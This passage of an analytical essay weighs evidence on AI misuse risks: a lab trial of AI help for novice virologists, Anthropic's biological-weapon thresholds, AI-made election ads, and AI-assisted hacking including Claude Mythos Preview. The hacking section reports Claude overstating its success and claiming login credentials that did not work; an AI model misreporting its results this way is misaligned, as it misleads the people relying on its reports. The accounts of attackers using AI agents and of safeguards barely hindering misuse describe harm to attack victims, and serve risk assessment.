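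The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance that randomization created between the groups. The team also compared the groups on four individual tasks besides the warm-up, without adjusting for the number of tests. If the four tests were independent and there was no real effect, at least one would still reach significance at the 5% level about 19% of the time.

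Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success about 1.4 times as likely on a hypothetical typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), while the actual counts give 0.79.

People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed. In the paper, the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. Active Site's shorter summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports 16 of 17. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward to later steps.

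### What nine successes can rule out

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a study of 150 people would have had 90% power to detect that difference. Both they and the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected far more people to succeed than actually did.

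With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a smaller effect, so it can't rule out that AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. Given the five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result.

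The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, far short of the 22-point gain the team had planned for. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of beginners into capable virologists within eight weeks, but only weak evidence about whether they helped a little or even doubled a small success rate.

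Citing the trial to show that AI gives beginners no help is therefore the same mistake as treating a short period without incidents as proof of safety. But the 1.4 estimate doesn't establish a gain either, since its interval includes no effect and some harm.

### Large gains on a computer

A second study from February 2026 found a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

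The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large gain, and beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and another 47 with technical training did the programming tasks. Some answers were available online, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they probably don't explain a difference this large.

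If AI had improved the odds of success in Active Site's laboratory as much as it did on these problems, about 17 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks, rather than four. Even allowing for the uncertainty in both studies, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The results are compatible because the studies involved different tasks. On a written problem, a beginner can succeed by copying the model's answer, and the models alone often did better than beginners using them. In a laboratory, the person still has to recognise when the advice is wrong, adapt it to the equipment and carry it out by hand, and one failure can spoil several days of work.

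Records from the laboratory trial fit this explanation. Participants with AI submitted their first request for DNA assembly materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners who need to see what healthy cells look like may learn more from a video than from text.

AI also produced no gain on one of Zhang and colleagues' own tasks, a long virology problem on which people with only the internet scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%. A possible reason is that the researchers had given everyone the paper the problem was based on, so AI couldn't help by finding it. If so, part of AI's advantage on the other tasks came from finding information, which matters less to someone who already has it.

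Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, which they call evidence that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. The result is worrying, but the questions came from scientific tests, and participants whose questions were never refused had no safeguards to get around. The figure doesn't show how the safeguards would respond to someone openly planning an attack.

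### How the trial differs from a real attempt

Some features of Active Site's trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the work. Participants could work openly, and they did separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project. A harmless virus is also generally simpler to build than influenza.

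Other features of the trial made success harder. A real group could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask a friend with a biology degree, all of which the trial prohibited. It might also be more motivated than students paid by the hour. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can use one to help diagnose problems. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

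Nobody knows whether these differences make the trial understate or overstate the risk overall, as METR acknowledges. The age of the models is easier to interpret, because later models are more capable. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and companies launched four new frontier models before it ended, so the result is best read as a baseline for mid-2025.

The trial's greatest limitation for assessing the threat is that it tested beginners. A trained scientist, like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, needs a different kind of help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. But an expert already knows much of what a model would tell a beginner.

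### Trained biologists and Anthropic's thresholds

Developers have tested experts on written plans. In late 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a virus-reconstruction plan as those who had only the internet. In April 2026, Anthropic published two more trials, this time using Claude Mythos Preview. Experts with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

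The 2024 OpenAI trial had found a gain of less than one point in ten for experts. The tasks and grading differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but given the newer result, the older one is no longer any reason for reassurance about trained people. The newer result still isn't evidence about laboratory work. Nobody has published a hands-on trial with experts, which would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score research that nobody has done before.

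Anthropic uses such evidence to judge whether its models have reached either of two thresholds. A model reaches *CB-1* if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches *CB-2* if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
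|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reached |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not reached |

Anthropic treats the first three models as having reached CB-1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

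A model that falls short of CB-2 can still be useful to experts. In June Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. A model might save a trained team months of work without being able to replace the team's best scientist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an update to the definition of CB-2, so the four "not reached" verdicts in a row were not all based on the same definition.

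These verdicts also depend heavily on the opinions of a few people. MCNAIR, which wrote the outside critique of Anthropic's assessments, points out that the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A panel that small can identify a serious weakness in a model, but it may easily miss what a different specialist could get the model to do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the verdicts, although it has published some that are uncomfortable for it.

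In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentary on the November release, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic has restricted access without waiting for certainty. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of the model has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research must apply for the version without them.

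### No repeat so far

Active Site intends to repeat the laboratory trial, but no completed repeat with newer models was public by early December 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, another AI developer, describes hands-on trials for more capable models as at an early stage. For its current model, Beam, the company ran only a small planning exercise, in which Beam helped beginners less than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. That comparison is a reasonable test of marginal risk, but it can't show whether either model would help in a laboratory.

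The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money, and recommends a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a trial gives a worrying result after a model's release, which it can't do for copies that people have already downloaded.

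A repeat would also need a better chance of detecting moderate effects. If about 6.6% of beginners again succeeded without AI, the organisers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could also give people more time to finish, or make progress through the individual steps the main measure. Partial progress is easier to detect with a small group, but an attacker would have to complete the whole process to produce a virus.

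## What happened when feared uses of AI reached the field

Laboratory trials measure what a technique could do, but not whether people will use it or what they will gain if they do. Two feared uses of AI have now spread far enough outside the laboratory to compare. Campaigns and their supporters have used AI-made images, audio and video in two American election cycles, and criminals and spies have used AI to break into computers. Experts warned loudly about both. So far nobody has shown that the fakes changed the result of a national election, but AI-assisted break-ins have done real damage.

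### The warnings before 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, soon after chatbots and image generators became widely available. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Six weeks before the 2024 election, more than half of Americans also said they were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to mislead (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025, *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*).

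Simon and Altay conclude that AI's predicted effects on elections did not happen, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more. They give several reasons. Changing large numbers of minds is hard with any tool, and so is reaching the right people, who have endless other things to look at. There is little evidence that AI-tailored messages to narrow groups work well. Party loyalty, income and upbringing shape votes more than any piece of content does, and people are choosy about whom they trust.

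The first reason has the best evidence. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman averaged 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising, then ran nine more. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In a later experiment, removing political ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on how they felt about the candidates. If professional ads barely persuade anyone, AI-made ads probably won't persuade many people either. A fake can contain a more damaging claim than an honest ad, but campaigns could always make false claims without AI.

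The AI researchers in the survey knew what the technology could produce, but the prediction also depended on how voters respond to political messages, which is a question for political scientists. Simon and Altay say they were sceptical for these reasons in 2023, before most of the votes, so their explanation isn't just hindsight.

But "zero" in these experiments means too small to detect. Researchers who ran an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters detected small effects on turnout. The evidence also comes mostly from American general elections, where party loyalty decides most votes. It is a weaker guide to primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and to small local races where voters know little about the candidates.

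### Seventy-one examples

Brennen and colleagues think it is premature to call 2024 "the AI election that wasn't," just as it was premature to predict a disaster. Their team at New York University tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI use in political communications and collected 71 examples. Three other databases they mention each had fewer than 100. A team at Purdue University, which also counted posts by ordinary users, collected just under 500, going back to 2017.

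These totals are small partly because the data are hard to get. Google and Meta label some political ads that contain AI-made material, but the data that researchers could download didn't include the labels. The New York team had to page through the companies' ad libraries looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They also asked political consultants to send in examples and received very few, perhaps because voters dislike AI and consultants didn't want to admit using it. Brennen and colleagues suggest adding a yes/no field to the downloadable data to show whether an ad uses AI.

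Researchers probably missed most uses of AI in 2024, so the small number they found is weak evidence that AI didn't matter. This undercount weakens Simon and Altay's argument about persuasion much less, because their argument doesn't depend on the number of cases. Even if campaigns had used ten times as much AI as anyone found, the field experiments would still predict a small effect on general elections.

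### The 2026 midterms

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election" and renewed the warning for the 2026 midterms. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reported a March poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

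There was far more AI to observe in the 2026 midterms. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has the most complete description of how AI ads were counted. The group had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May, with about $20 million spent on airing them. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent. Republican candidates and groups that supported them accounted for 83% of the money. The total passed $137 million in October, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024.

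That comparison sounds more dramatic than it is. It implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle, but that low figure probably reflects how few such ads anyone could identify as much as how few there were. The 2026 figure is also only about 1.6% of all political ad spending, based on the total in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026).

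The $187 million figure overstates deception because the Wesleyan group's list includes ads that were only "enhanced" with AI, so an ad with one harmless AI-made background can count in full. It also understates deception because the group found its ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's observations, which would miss an undisclosed fake good enough to fool everybody. The group's finding that 69% of the ads had no disclaimer is probably too low as well, because ads with a disclaimer are the easiest to find.

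Some of the fakes were plainly meant to attribute invented statements to real people. PolitiFact describes a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appearing to say Jesus was "a radical feminist". One group posted this and five other AI-made attacks on Talarico within several days.

In May, political strategists and experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought AI-made ads appeared effective. After the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won.

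### What a null result would need

Those losses are weak evidence that the ads had no effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that Talarico won by three points but would have won by five without the fakes. The fakes would then have moved the margin by two points, a very large effect for political advertising, and he would still have won. Attackers also tend to spend money on opponents they think could win, so heavily faked candidates should do better than average even if every fake loses them votes.

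Comparing the parties doesn't help much either. Republicans bought most of the AI-made ads and did badly, but the president's party has lost seats in the House of Representatives at almost every midterm since the Second World War.

To measure the effect, researchers would have to choose at random who sees an ad, and make two comparisons. Showing the ad to some people and nothing to others tests whether the ad works. Showing some people an AI-made version and others a conventional version of the same message tests whether AI made it work better, which is the marginal risk. The second effect is likely to be smaller, and so harder to find.

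The number of people needed to detect an effect rises very quickly as the effect gets smaller. The table assumes a close race, two groups of equal size, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Change in a candidate's share of the vote | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | About 10,000 |
| 1 point | About 39,000 |
| 0.25 points | About 630,000 |

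Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. An effect could therefore decide an important race and still be too small to detect without an exceptionally large experiment. That doesn't make it likely that AI-made ads had such an effect, but it limits what anyone can infer from election results alone. After 2026, nobody has shown an effect on votes, and decades of experiments give good reason to expect a small one, but this evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim that the ads "did not sway voters."

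Votes also don't capture every effect of the ad, since someone could come away believing that Talarico really said those words about Jesus and vote for him anyway. Detecting that would take a survey of people's beliefs, with a comparison group that never saw the ad.

State laws are another possible reason for a small effect. FiftyPlusOne reports that at least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads. As with the year-2000 repairs, the best check is a comparison with places that took less precaution, here the states without such laws. A large share of the ads had no disclaimer, which suggests that the laws did not restrain campaigns much, though some of those ads ran in states that didn't require one.

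Counting ads also misses other uses of AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists using it to simulate how voters would react to events and to scan social media for changes in opinion. These uses deceive nobody, but they could still help a campaign spend its money better. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reports that data AI companies gathered in this election will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. How worrying that is depends on whether narrow targeting works, and Simon and Altay found the evidence for that weak.

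### Harms that got less attention

People were already using deepfakes to hurt individuals while experts were worrying about elections. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, nearly all showing women who had not consented. The tools have since become much easier to use. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

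Criminals have also used AI to commit fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million to the criminals.

These uses don't face the obstacles that Simon and Altay describe. A fraudster has to persuade only one employee who expects instructions from a boss, not millions of people who already have firm opinions. Somebody who makes a sexual image of a classmate doesn't have to persuade anyone, since the image humiliates its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake. People who predicted around 2020 that convincing fakes would do serious harm were therefore right about the harm, even if they misjudged where it would occur.

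Another feared harm is much harder to observe. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will begin to doubt things that are real. A politician caught on tape can then say that the tape is fake. Surveys could track whether trust is falling, but the cause would be hard to identify. Simon and Altay suggest that alarming talk about AI and elections can itself reduce trust in democracy. A fall in trust could therefore come from the fakes, the warnings about them, or something unrelated to AI.

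### Hacking moves from exercises to incidents

The evidence on hacking changed quickly between the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The first, from January 2025, relied mostly on tests, in which AI models could do hacking exercises of low and medium difficulty. It also reported that state-backed groups were exploring the use of AI to survey their targets. In the second, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations.

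Several incidents came to light between the two editions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help extort them. In November it described a more ambitious case, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

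The November report also described a weakness in the technique. Claude often overstated its success and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A laboratory exercise that measures only whether a model reached its goal would not have shown how much this slows down a real operation.

Both accounts came from Anthropic, whose product the attackers had used. Unlike outsiders, the company can see what people ask its models to do, but it published few details that other investigators could check. A handful of reported cases also doesn't amount to a track record, because nobody knows how many attackers tried to use AI and gave up, or how many succeeded with a model whose maker wasn't monitoring its use.

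### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, but did not release it to the public. Critics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, which can help advertise a product.

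The most careful answer is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence. It distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of a flaw. The public argument had often treated these two abilities as one, but an attack on a previously unknown flaw needs both.

Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and plotted the scores of successive models. Scores had risen in a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview scored about as well as that trend would predict for a model released seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, but only by about three months (90% interval 1 to 5).

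Epoch AI found two reasons why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and the version that organisations received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum, which hid any difference between them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested advanced models on a more realistic task. It built simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole sequence of attack steps on its own. On one network, Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it in any of ten attempts.

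Three successes in ten attempts are strong evidence of what Mythos Preview can do but weak evidence of how often it would succeed, because they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos Preview and an equally good rival made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, there would be about a 10% chance that all three were Mythos Preview's. The attempts were also made on a simulated network, so they don't show how the model would do against a company with a security team. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on risks from AI, notes that the institute's analysis broadly agreed with Anthropic's claims but was more measured about breaking into well-defended systems (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

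### Did Mythos find more flaws?

The evidence on finding flaws at first looks even more impressive. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious software flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Wiblin points to the Firefox browser, where security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April.

But organisations were also looking much harder. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use of its models, so the rise could have come from more searching rather than a better model. The Firefox figures help a little to separate these explanations. Fixes had already risen to about 65 a month in February and March, when the developers combined a new search system with an older Claude model. Wiblin thinks the system and Mythos both made a large difference. The comparison would be more convincing if we knew that the developers put in the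 same money and effort each month.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the project had used before. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws.

That is a reasonable reading, but curl may equally well have had hardly any flaws left to find. It is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had already searched it. In that case even a perfect tool would have found very little, which makes curl a poor test for comparing tools.

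The startup AISLE offers different evidence against a leap. It says that even some small, freely downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw someone else has found may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers could settle it by giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same unexamined programs and the same budget, then counting the confirmed flaws. Without such an experiment, Epoch AI concludes only that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws, as were earlier models, and that its advantage lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

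Anthropic also published *hashes* of reports on unfixed flaws, which makes its claims easier to check later. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the document is public, anybody can confirm that the two match. The company therefore committed itself to specific claims without telling attackers where the flaws were. Few people who warn about a new threat make claims that can be proved wrong in this way.

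### The disaster that did not come

Some sceptics argued more simply that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and no catastrophe had followed, so the fears about Mythos must have been exaggerated.

Epoch AI's index shows that the argument's first step was mistaken, because the comparison held only for the early version. The argument also allowed very little time for attacks to come to light. Epoch AI published its review two months after organisations received Mythos Preview, and criminals who gain access to a network may wait longer than that before doing anything the victim would notice. The lack of attacks using Mythos Preview is almost no evidence about its abilities, because few would-be attackers had access to it.

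The lack of a visible disaster also counts more against some claims than others. In April Wiblin had called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". If the public had been given a model that could do that, thousands of people would have tried it within days, and the results would have been impossible to miss. Two months without a visible disaster are therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 had no such ability, but very weak evidence against the more modest claim that such models make skilled attackers faster. Wiblin later withdrew his "almost any computer" claim for other reasons, such as that iPhones are so well protected that only the best state-backed groups have shown they can break into them remotely. He still thought the lack of a visible disaster was not very strong evidence of exaggeration, and put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50/50.

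He lists several possible reasons why there was no disaster, and the rise in software fixes suggests another. In principle, we can tell these explanations apart, because each would lead us to expect different things to happen as well.

| Possible reason for the quiet | What else we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| The danger was exaggerated | Outside testers find no unusual jump in ability |
| Safeguards on public models are working | Companies' records show many blocked attempts, and trouble starts when equally good models without safeguards appear |
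| Attackers have broken in without anyone noticing | Investigators later discover intrusions that began in the spring |
| Attackers are slow to change their habits | Most crime continues with stolen passwords and other familiar methods |
| GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview | Better tests show a clear gap between the two |
| Defenders fixed the flaws first | Fixes rise sharply before attacks do |

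By June there was evidence against the first explanation, at least for exploits, and in favour of the last two. Testing the others would take months or years. More than one explanation can be true, and if some of them are right, the quiet is temporary.

The argument over hype was partly about timing. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, ordinary progress would have produced a model as good at building exploits by about November 2026. A government that dismissed the April warning as exaggerated would have faced the same problem within seven months.

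### What attackers did with AI agents

The newer cases in Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse, such as the break-in by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate and the Russian malware operation, look like familiar crime and spying done with much less human labour. They don't resemble the sudden collapse of a country's infrastructure that people had been predicting since 1991.

The number of victims in the ShinyHunters case, roughly 200 organisations, doesn't show how much AI added. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to break into companies' accounts with the data firm Snowflake. Investigators notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected, and somebody using the ShinyHunters name offered some of the data for sale. That is about as many organisations as in the 2026 case, and the criminals apparently had no help from AI agents. The share of the work that people no longer had to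 do is better evidence of uplift. If one criminal can now do what used to take a team, there should eventually be more attacks, though not necessarily bigger ones. Measuring this effect would require counting attacks over time, including those carried out without AI.

Attackers' speed may matter more than their skill. A commenter on Wiblin's article who works in intrusion detection and response said the biggest problem was how little time defenders now had before attackers exploited a flaw. Attackers who automate even part of their work can finish before an understaffed security team has read the alert. This is one person's impression, but Epoch AI also expects that wide access to such models would force organisations to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

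### The bottleneck test

A technique makes a large difference when it removes the obstacle that was stopping most attempts, but only a small one when it improves a step that was already easy. In an invented example, a campaign spends $1 million on an ad, with $50,000 going to production and the rest to airtime. If AI makes production free, the campaign can buy about 5% more airtime. Simon and Altay cite a review in which 1% more advertising raised a product's sales by an average of 0.12%. If votes responded in the same way, a generous assumption given the field experiments, the extra airtime would increase the ad's effect on votes by a trivial amount. Campaigns spent $187 million on promoting AI-made ads, which suggests that getting people to watch was still expensive.

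Hacking was limited by a shortage of skilled working time, which AI agents supply directly. Asking what was scarce also helps explain the other cases, including the laboratory trial, in which AI gave beginners plenty of information but couldn't do the hands-on work for them.

| Use of AI | What had been scarce | Did AI supply it? | How soon can outsiders see the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes meant to change an election | Voters' attention and willingness to change their minds | Mostly not | Perhaps never, since votes are secret and small shifts are hard to measure |
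| Sexual images of real people | The skill to make a convincing fake | Yes | Often within days, once the victim finds out |
| Fraud by imitating a colleague | A convincing face or voice | Yes | As soon as somebody misses the money |
| Extortion after a break-in | Skilled working time | To a large extent | Within weeks, because the criminals have to contact the victim |
| Espionage | Skilled working time and new exploits | In part | Often after months or years |
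| A beginner building a virus | Practical laboratory skill | Not with mid-2025 models | An outbreak would be obvious, but its origin might not be |

The last column affects how we should read the others. Extortionists announce themselves and spies don't, so the public record will overstate how common extortion is relative to espionage. With election fakes, unlike hidden intrusions, everybody could see people using the technique, but nobody could see whether it worked.

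The bottleneck is easy to name after the event, and a handful of cases chosen with hindsight can't prove that the test works. The test is more useful when applied in advance, as Simon and Altay did for elections in 2023. Its answer can also change when the technique changes. In an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, people talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for video ads. If that result holds up in real campaigns, AI would be helping with persuasion itself, which fake videos never did.

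Getting voters' attention would still be hard, because most hang up on campaigns, while the participants had agreed to talk. But a Republican operative told Axios in April 2026 that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were coming. The results of the 2026 midterms would be a poor guide to what those calls could do, because most of the AI use that anyone counted was in ads.

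## Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

Whether a 2% chance of disaster is worth acting on depends on what protection costs and how much harm it would prevent. Meteorologists worked out the arithmetic long ago for people deciding whether to protect themselves from bad weather. It applies equally well to a threat with no track record, as long as someone is willing to put rough figures on it.

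### The threshold for action

Suppose a protective measure costs C, the harm would cause a loss L, and the measure removes a share e of that loss. If the harm has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Taking the measure costs C plus the loss that remains, p × (1 − e) × L. The measure is worth taking when that total is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p > C / (e × L)

In an invented example, checks on DNA orders cost $10 million, an engineered epidemic would cost $2 billion, and the checks would prevent half of that loss. The checks save money on average if the probability of an epidemic is above 10 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 1%. If the probability is 3%, doing nothing costs $60 million on average, and the checks reduce this to $40 million, including their own cost. If the probability is 0.5%, the checks raise the average cost from $10 million to $15 million.

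Comparing the costs of the two mistakes gives the same threshold. A false alarm wastes $10 million. A missed warning loses the $1 billion that the checks would have saved, minus the $10 million they would have cost, or $990 million. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), a study of weather warnings, divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of both costs, which here is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. In its example of a rising river, forecasters should warn of a flooded causeway when the probability reaches 50%, because a miss is as bad as a false alarm. For a higher flood that closes the primary school, the threshold is 25%.

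People can agree on the probability and still disagree about what to do. The four officials below all put the chance of the epidemic at 2%.

| What the official believes | Cost | Loss | Share prevented | Threshold | Decision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figures above are right | $10 million | $2 billion | 50% | 1% | Act |
| Attackers would use suppliers that don't check orders | $10 million | $2 billion | 10% | 5% | Don't act |
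| The checks would also delay vaccine research | $50 million | $2 billion | 50% | 5% | Don't act |
| The epidemic would be ten times worse | $10 million | $20 billion | 50% | 0.1% | Act |

The officials disagree about suppliers, laboratories and epidemics, so better evidence about what AI can do would not settle their argument. Someone who says "there is no evidence of a threat" may mean that the proposed measure is expensive or wouldn't work, which is a better objection and deserves a separate answer.

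Low confidence in a probability is not in itself a reason to act or to do nothing. Suppose an analyst knows so little that 0.1% and 5.9% seem equally likely to be the right figure. The average is 3%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the checks are worth buying. A colleague who is very confident in 3% should make the same choice today. If the two equally likely figures were 0.1% and 0.9%, the average would be 0.5%, and the analyst should not buy the checks.

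### How many false alarms to accept

A low threshold means that many warnings will prove false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work this out for Aesop's fable. Each alarm takes an hour from six villagers, which costs $60 at $10 an hour, while a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The false alarm costs a tenth as much as the attack, so the boy should have shouted whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then have been false without any mistake on his part, but the villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

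Thirteen of Mazur's 31 technology alarms (42%) were mistaken. Whether that is too many depends on the losses each false alarm caused and the harm the true ones prevented, so the figure alone doesn't show that people were too cautious.

The opposite mistake is to assume that false alarms do no harm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models the warnings before Pearl Harbor, points out that an analyst has an incentive to immediately issue the most serious alert that carries no penalty if it proves false.

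Warning less often can make sense if people ignore a source that is often wrong. Roulston and Smith model listeners who become more likely to respond as the warning threshold rises. In their simplest version, where protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold rises from nearly zero to about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

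The model gives little reason to withhold warnings about a threat with no track record. In it, raising the warning threshold helps most when forecasters are often confident, and very little when confident forecasts are rare and listeners respond only to near-certainty. Nobody is likely to be 60% sure of an unprecedented attack in the coming year, so a government that waited for 60% would probably never warn. Roulston and Smith would rather forecasters gave honest probabilities and let the people who bear the consequences decide what to do.

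The threshold for acting is another reason a good tournament score is weak evidence of skill at judging catastrophes. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) says that a standard skill measure based on the Brier score equals the average value of a set of forecasts to users whose cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only a twentieth of those users have a threshold below 5%. A forecaster can therefore score well on average while being little help to a government whose threshold is 1%.

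### Acting now or waiting for a study

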